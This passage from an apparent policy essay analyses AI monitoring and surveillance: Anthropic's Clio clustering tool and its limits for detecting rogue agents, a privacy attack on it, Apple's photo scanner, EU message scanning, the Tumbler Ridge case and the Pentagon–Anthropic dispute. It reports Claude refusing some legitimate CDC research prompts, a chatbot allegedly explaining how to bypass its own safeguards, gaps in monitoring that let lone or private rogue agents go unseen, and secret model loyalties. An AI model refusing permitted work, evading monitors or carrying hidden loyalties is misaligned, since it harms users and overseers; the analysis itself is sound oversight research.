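5. A Claude model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could identify a person or a small group.

The sorting method, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the conversations so as to minimise

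Σᵢ ‖*xᵢ* − *μ*(*i*)‖²,

where *xᵢ* is the list of numbers for conversation *i* and *μ*(*i*) is the nearest centre. Every conversation has to belong to some cluster. A very unusual one therefore either joins a large cluster that fits it badly or forms a tiny one, which the third step removes.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price, processing 1,000 conversations a year from one user would cost about 49 cents, compared with the $140 a year that Bostrom considered affordable for a freedom tag.

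### Testing Clio's accuracy and privacy

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude invent 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right one of 20 categories, where random guessing would get 5 percent right. On a second set of invented conversations, about harmful topics such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 percent. The researchers attribute part of the fall to Claude's reluctance to write about such topics, which lowered the quality of the test data. The lower figure is still more relevant to detecting misconduct.

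An automated checker tested Clio's privacy protection by rating 5,000 real conversations and the summaries and cluster descriptions Clio produced from them. About 10 percent of the conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group, compared with about 1.5 percent of the first summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. But there are far fewer descriptions than conversations. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the cost estimate assumes, the test covered only about 50 descriptions, and finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 percent. The checker is itself a Claude model, though it was right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples.

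These privacy results describe the version of Clio that Anthropic uses for research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it removes the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts and read conversations that the company has flagged.

This version found three kinds of coordinated abuse. One network of automated accounts was generating keywords to manipulate search engines, the accounts in another all used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play, and several accounts were reselling access to Claude. No single conversation in the first network broke the rules, and only the pattern across accounts revealed it. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's other detectors, which had wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons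 & Dragons monsters.

### What Clio could reveal about rogue AI

If rogue agents relied on Claude for their reasoning, a tool like Clio could plausibly detect that many accounts were doing similar strange work. Many of the agents on the German wiki received identical questions, which is the kind of pattern that clustering is good at finding. But they were OpenAI's own agents, so a tool that analysed only customers' conversations would have missed them. A company could apply the same method to its own agents' transcripts without exposing any customer who had not contributed to them.

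A lone agent is much harder to find. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, even a single case of extreme misuse. Sampling makes this worse. If a service handles 100 million conversations and analysts examine 250,000, a rogue network responsible for 1,000 conversations would appear in the sample only two or three times. A company could afford to process all 100 million, which would cost about $49,000 at Clio's 2024 price, but Clio would then be processing every customer's conversations.

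Clio also excludes some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. Like every tool of this kind, it cannot monitor a model that somebody runs privately.

### Outside researchers and an attack on Clio

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers chose the questions and received only clusters and counts.

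According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, but not to anyone who used it.

According to the appendix, cluster descriptions also tend to "assume the worst". Claude's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers not to use the descriptions to measure how common a harm is. An investigator looking for rogue agents would face the same problem, since an alarming description may cover mostly innocent conversations.

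Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an outsider could extract one person's secrets by adding conversations to those Clio analyses. They attacked their own copy of Clio and used invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attacker confidently named a disease in 65 percent of cases, and those answers were nearly always right. With Claude models the figure was 17 percent. In a harder test with 100,000 conversations, it fell to 2 percent, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

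Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but far too difficult for the reward, because it reveals the sampling period only after a study is finished, and because people review the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher's acquaintances might know the details in advance, and that malicious groups already send AI companies very large numbers of conversations. The danger to a typical user looks small. Clio does not delete the original conversations, so someone who wanted one dissident's would probably find it easier to steal them from the company or get a court order.

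Formal guarantees would be stronger than instructions to a model. Annamalai and colleagues mention URANIA, a later system that has them. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the chance of any result. If the guarantee covers everything one account wrote, then

P(alarm, with the account) ≤ e^ε × P(alarm, without it),

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose that ε is 1 and that the published results would trigger a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time. Adding one rogue account could then raise the chance of an alarm to at most 0.27 percent. A system that reliably hides every individual also hides a lone rogue agent, so a company that wants to find one has to give up this guarantee for at least some of its monitoring.

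### Apple's plan to match photos

An automated inspector could find a privately run model only by running on the owner's machine. In August 2021, Apple proposed a similar scanner that would have checked photos on an iPhone before the phone uploaded them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash. Unlike an ordinary hash, NeuralHash was meant to give the same result for copies of a picture that differed only in size or quality. The phone would then compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list of known abuse images, supplied by child protection organisations, and attach an encrypted voucher to the photo. The phone's owner would not learn whether the photo had matched.

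Apple would not learn of any matches either until an account had about 30 of them. Each matching voucher contained one share of a secret key, and Apple needed about 30 shares to reconstruct it. The shares work like points on a graph. It takes two points to determine a straight line and 30 to determine a certain type of curve, so 29 would leave that curve unknown. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports.

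Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was below one in a trillion per year. With a billion accounts, that would mean one false flag every thousand years. The threshold explains how such a low figure is possible. If *n* photos each have a probability *p* of matching by accident, the number of false matches is roughly a Poisson variable with mean λ = *np*, and

P(at least 30) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to 29.

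In a library of a million photos with one false match per million, the expected number of false matches, λ, is 1, and the probability of wrongly flagging the account is about 10^(−33). But the formula assumes that false matches are independent, and ten nearly identical shots of the same scene might all match the same wrong fingerprint. The formula also doesn't cover deliberate fakes.

Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. An attacker might therefore be able to send a victim harmless-looking pictures that the scanner would treat as illegal. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, that its servers would run a second, independent check, and that a person would review the images before Apple made a report. These were reasonable answers to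 the danger of false reports, but an attacker might still cause Apple's staff to look at an innocent person's photos.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and other prominent computer security researchers, objects to scanning on people's devices in general. It argues that such scanning can fail, that criminals can evade it and that governments can abuse it, and it rejects the claim that keeping the scan on the device makes it more secure. The list of targets carries the greatest risk of abuse. The phone would search for whatever was on the list, and neither its owner nor an independent researcher could lawfully inspect the images to check. Apple planned to require that each fingerprint come from organisations under at least two governments, and to publish a hash of the whole list, which would have shown that every phone had the same list but not what was on it.

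Apple postponed its photo-scanning plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. A company executive later explained the decision by saying that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as critics had argued.

A scanner for forbidden AI models would be weaker than Apple's photo scanner and harder to justify. An exact fingerprint would miss a model after any further training, while a looser one might flag lawful models built in a similar way. The scanner would also depend on the owner's operating system, so a malicious operator would be much less likely to have it than an ordinary computer user. A model file, unlike an image of child abuse, may also be legal for some people to possess.

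### Europe's dispute over scanning messages

The European Union has argued about similar technology since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online that critics call "Chat Control". The proposal would have let authorities order a messaging service to scan its users' messages, even end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read (Mondaq, *Chat Control*). In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired negotiations among the governments, proposed dropping these orders and permanently allowing companies to scan voluntarily. Critics quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025) think the governments' text would still pressure services to scan.

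Temporary EU rules that allowed platforms to scan voluntarily for child abuse expired on 3 April 2026. On 9 July a vote in the European Parliament to reject their return failed. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reports 314 votes for rejection and 276 against, but rejection needed 360. EU governments then approved the rules, which apply until 3 April 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. Parliament won an exclusion for encrypted messages. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains that this also rules out scanning a message on the device before encryption, which the old rules had permitted.

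The two accounts differ on when a person must check a match. Bluewin reports that companies may pass on a suspected case only after a human has verified it. Kosmo says this duty applies mainly to previously unknown images and possible attempts to groom a child, so a match with a known image might go to the authorities without human review.

At the beginning of December, the permanent law was still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content and were due to meet again on 8 December. Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament wants scanning to target particular users with a judge's permission, while the Commission and the governments disagree. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, publicises an open letter from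 nearly 600 scientists against indiscriminate scanning in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

Requiring a judge's permission would limit the scanner to particular suspects instead of everyone. That would protect most users, but it would also prevent the scanner from finding offenders whom nobody suspects yet, and finding them is the main attraction of an automated inspector.

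### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT before the shooting. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that an automated system flagged the attacker's descriptions of gun violence in June 2025, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

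OpenAI decided not to report the account to the police. It told CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026) that it contacts police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the account had not appeared to meet this standard. It added that too many reports would harm privacy and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

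Automated monitoring had already detected the account, so better detection would not have led to a report. A lower reporting threshold might have, but it is unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns.

A lower threshold would also affect many other people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, ten of them are planning an attack, and the company has the detector from the earlier cloud example, which wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent users. Its staff would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people. If they cleared 99 percent of them, the police would still receive the names of about 1,000 innocent people.

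OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only when police released the attacker's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. The company promised the Canadian government better detection of banned users who return, stronger procedures for contacting police, and a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement. Recognising banned users reliably could require every customer to prove their identity, which might end anonymous use for everybody.

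Important facts are still in dispute. In September 2026 an American journalist published some of the attacker's conversations with the chatbot. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that they showed the chatbot explaining how to get around its own safeguards, and *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes further allegations from November. If the allegations are accurate, the company failed in what its product said as well as in what its staff reported. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is contesting the order.

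A disaster involving rogue AI would create the same pressure. If an agent had used a company's model, people would ask why the company had not reported the account, and the company's safest policy would be to report many more accounts. Systems built to enforce a company's terms of service would then supply names to the police. A milder form of function creep already exists at Anthropic, which routinely passes grouped data about violations from outside research projects to its enforcement team.

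### Whether reading by a machine is surveillance

The argument that machine reading is not surveillance is that people see very little of what the machine reads. Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations to check Clio's summaries, while Clio processed a million for its study of how people use Claude. If a company would otherwise employ people to read its customers' conversations, replacing most of them with a machine leaves fewer people who could gossip about those customers or blackmail them. The legal scholar William Simon, writing in Boston Review, criticises "implausibly expansive" ideas of privacy and points out that being watched can also be reassuring, as on a busy street.

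The case against machine monitoring begins with its effect on behavior. The writer Maciej Cegłowski, quoted by Schneier (2019) in *Maciej Cegłowski on Privacy in the Information Age*, sees value in keeping the small details of daily life free from monitoring by people or machines. Somebody who knows that a machine may report them to the police has a reason to avoid certain questions, even if no human ever reads what they ask. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had fallen after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that people can become more cautious without any sign that an official has looked at them personally.

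How careful a machine reader makes people about what they write probably depends on what can happen to them as a result. A version of Clio that only counts topics threatens no individual user. If its results can lead to a ban or a police visit, users have about as much reason to be careful as they would with a human reader, and perhaps more, because a machine can read everything.

The other objection is that the target can change. Police have to retrain a dog to find something new, but Apple's scanner would have needed only new entries on a list, and Clio needs only a new question. A question about agents copying themselves to other machines could be replaced with one about people organising a strike, and the output would still be short, accurate and free of irrelevant private details. Structured transparency limits what a system reveals beyond the answer, so it protects people much better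 from bad design than from a harmful question.

Controls on what the machine searches for therefore matter at least as much as encryption. A company could publish each category it searches for, let an outside body approve changes, and report how many conversations its staff opened and how many names it gave to the police. None of this would reveal a customer's words, and users who disliked what the company disclosed could move to another service. They couldn't do that if a government ran the machine. Such government use of AI is at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

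## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the use of AI as a watcher

Thousands of AI analysts working day and night could help a government find rogue AI deployments. They could compare chip deliveries with power readings, check a developer's account of a training run, and trace an intruder through an attacked company's logs. In his 2022 essay *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky compares AI development to a race in which everyone wants to be ahead but anyone who moves too fast can cause a catastrophe. A careful developer that builds powerful and safe AI still has to deal with less careful rivals, and Karnofsky sees global monitoring as one use for such AI.

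The same analysts could monitor people just as easily. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic began a public dispute over whether the US military could use Anthropic's model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was still in court at the end of November.

### The defender's advantage

AI analysts would be most useful for checking false positives. If each account took an hour, a thousand analysts could check the imaginary cloud provider's 10,000 false positives in ten hours, a job that would take one human investigator years. At Bollinger and colleagues' figure of $75 a day per agent, the checks would cost about $31,000.

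A hostile AI can also run many copies of itself. Defenders normally have more machines and lawful access to the relevant logs, but their advantage is still uncertain. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack described their own AI analysts as often unreliable, and a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. AI analysts are also limited to the records they have. Once analysis becomes cheap, access to records becomes the main obstacle, so an agency has a stronger reason to ask for more.

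The argument also assumes that whoever controls the monitoring systems is careful and will use them only against dangerous AI. Karnofsky writes for people who may be about to develop very powerful AI and want to avoid a disaster. A government or company with other aims could use the same systems to pursue them.

### What it costs to read everyone's words

Mass surveillance used to need an enormous workforce. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, or one watcher for every 60 people. At that ratio, watching eight billion people would take more than 130 million watchers.

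AI needs far less labour. Suppose that each person speaks about 16,000 words a day, that a word averages 1.3 tokens, and that a cheap model reads a million tokens for $0.07. Reading everything that eight billion people say in a year would then cost

8 × 10^9 × 16,000 × 365 × 1.3 × $0.07 / 10^6 ≈ $4 billion.

That is about 53 cents per person, compared with the $140 that Bostrom allowed for a freedom tag. Monitoring the population of the United States would cost about $180 million a year. A model that cost 40 times as much per token would raise the worldwide figure to about $170 billion.

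The calculation covers only the reading. Putting microphones near everyone, transmitting the sound and turning it into text would probably cost much more. A year of text would fill about 280 petabytes (280 million gigabytes), which would be comparatively easy to store, but recordings would take up far more space.

Following up on flags could also be expensive. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people each day and each flag took an hour to check, checking them all would take a million investigators working eight hours a day. That is still only one investigator for every 8,000 people, and AI could do part of their work.

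A government could avoid most of the cost of collecting data by starting with what people already write or companies already sell. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes a hypothetical American crackdown in which federal agencies legally buy bulk data to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, AI personas join protesters' private chat groups, and police receive advice on whom to arrest. Ball, who reported on the Snowden documents for the Guardian, argues that all the necessary technology already exists. He says the NSA of that time collected more than it could analyse, and that AI removes that limit.

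Ball's scenario is invented, and he does not show that any agency has combined these tools this way. But he makes the important point that most of the usual objections to mass surveillance assume it works badly. False positives, for example, are a strong argument against an inaccurate detector. If AI became accurate enough to avoid most of them, a government could correctly identify everyone who had organised a peaceful protest, and critics would have to argue that it should not have this information at all.

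### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms, which neither side disputes. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection. It could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, a limit that did not cover the other 95 percent of the world's population.

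Once Anthropic delivered a model, it had no direct way to enforce these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. If an analyst had used Claude to search the messages of millions of Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody told the company.

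In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

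The Pentagon denied wanting to do what the clause prohibited. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the military to call for permission if it needed an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

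This is a serious argument, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives. But a promise to obey the law protects people only as far as the law does. If agencies may legally buy bulk data about Americans and search it with AI, "all lawful uses" includes that, whether or not Parnell would call it mass surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

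Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon made its formal designation in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

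| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

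In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled that the government illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged. Lin also noted that the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

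The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In their order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges wrote that Anthropic had been designated because it refused to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. In September, two of the three judges upheld the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they thought it reasonable to fear that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and the contract permitted.

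Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind this conclusion. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had found similar evidence much weaker. In the incident she examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. She also found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

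Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Under her reading, a supplier that openly declines a job is different from one that secretly sabotages it. This difference matters for monitoring because a government can plan around a restriction only if it knows about it.

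Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

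Neither ruling settles whether the military may use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to either side controlling that decision, and criticises Congress for leaving the public's privacy to private negotiations between military officials and an AI company. The criticism applies even if the company means well, because its executives may change their minds or it may lose the contract to a more accommodating rival. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

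### Obedient AI in the hands of the powerful

An intelligence agency can be a legitimate operator of aligned AI and still want to monitor journalists, and a system that did this efficiently would count as aligned. Alignment makes the monitoring system less likely to pursue its own aims, but it does not restrain the people who instruct it.

It is hard to know how intelligence agencies already use such systems. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, concludes that the UK's agencies appear to use AI to gather and analyse vast amounts of public and private data, and can probably use it to map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. It also finds that the British government exempts the agencies from many of its rules on AI, which leaves few safeguards on how they use it.

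Most of the evidence is indirect. The group relied on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements, and it often writes that the agencies "appear" to do something. For instance, it cites an extra £330 million over four years for a government fund that invests in national security technology, but this funding does not show what the agencies do with AI. The finding about legal exemptions is stronger because anyone can read the rules. The government is partly responsible for the uncertainty because it keeps the agencies' work secret. An independent inspector with access could establish how they use AI without publishing their methods.

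*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a more extreme danger, that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It starts from the fact that rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can resign or talk to the press. The Stasi needed the cooperation of more than a quarter of a million people, and the public learned the details of the NSA's phone records programme because a contractor leaked them. AI watchers could carry out the same surveillance with very few human witnesses.

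The paper describes three ways in which control could become dangerously concentrated:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them.
- Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests do not reveal.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Davidson and colleagues argue that the risk exists whether or not developers solve the alignment problem. If they solve it, they could align AI to one ruler. If they fail without realising it, the plotters might seize power with AI that later turns on them.

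The paper makes no claim about how many people would attempt a coup, and its scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and political strategy. Mass surveillance needs much less capable AI, so it could become a problem earlier. It could also make a later coup easier by helping a leader find opponents before they organise.

The worry about secret loyalties gives some support to the Pentagon. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most dangerous source of them, and a military that cannot inspect a model has reason to fear what its supplier may have put there. But they recommend auditing models and buying from several suppliers. Removing a restriction stated in the contract would not reveal whether the model has a secret loyalty.

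### Who could restrain the watchers

A government that wanted AI to search for rogue deployments could require several independent people to approve any search of private records. If three officials judged independently and each would wrongly approve an abusive search 20 percent of the time, all three would approve it only 0.8 percent of the time. The protection would largely disappear if the same minister had appointed all three, or if the approvers were copies of one AI model. Approval takes time, and OpenAI's agents read hundreds of secrets in a few hours, so a sensible rule would let one person suspend a suspicious program immediately but require several to approve reading anyone's messages.

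Anthropic's contract banned a use that the company could not see, and independent audits of the searches would fill that gap. The agency's system could record every query in a log that the agency cannot alter, and an inspector from outside the executive branch could read it. At $0.07 per million tokens, an AI model could read a million queries of 1,000 tokens each for $70. It would be harder to give the inspector full access and enough independence to report what the log contains. The log would also need protection, because it would reveal secret investigations and the names of innocent people.

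A narrow mandate would state which records the AI may search and for what. To detect rogue AI, it might allow searches of server logs for a particular stolen model and forbid any other use of the results. This is almost the opposite of "all lawful uses". The drawback is that officials might have to ignore evidence of an ordinary crime. Legislators would probably make an exception for murder, and each exception would make the next one easier to justify, so the mandate needs an auditor who can check that officials obey it.

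Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power, but they do not guarantee that it ends. The NSA's authority to collect phone records lapsed only after the agency had stopped using it, and EU governments restored their temporary rules on scanning messages a few months after the rules expired. An expiry date works better if, before the vote on renewal, an auditor has to publish results such as how many rogue deployments the searches found and how many people's records officials opened.

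Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. A watcher that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant human staff used to provide, and because every copy would refuse, that protection would not depend on a few brave employees. But it would not cover legal surveillance, and the model would have to recognise that an order was illegal. An agency could divide a search of the whole population into millions of requests about one person each, every one of which might look like routine police work. A model that is too cautious will also refuse legitimate tasks, as Claude did with some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

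If the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because its model might refuse tasks, even if the supplier is honest about this and means no harm. The ruling concerned tasks that the Pentagon considered permitted, so it does not endorse illegal orders. But the Pentagon itself would decide which tasks are permitted, and it could replace a model that refused with one that complied.

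Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would prevent one company from controlling the military's AI, but it would not preserve limits on surveillance if every supplier had to give them up. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under that policy, Congress would have to write any limit that Anthropic or another supplier wanted to keep into a law that covered every model the Pentagon used.
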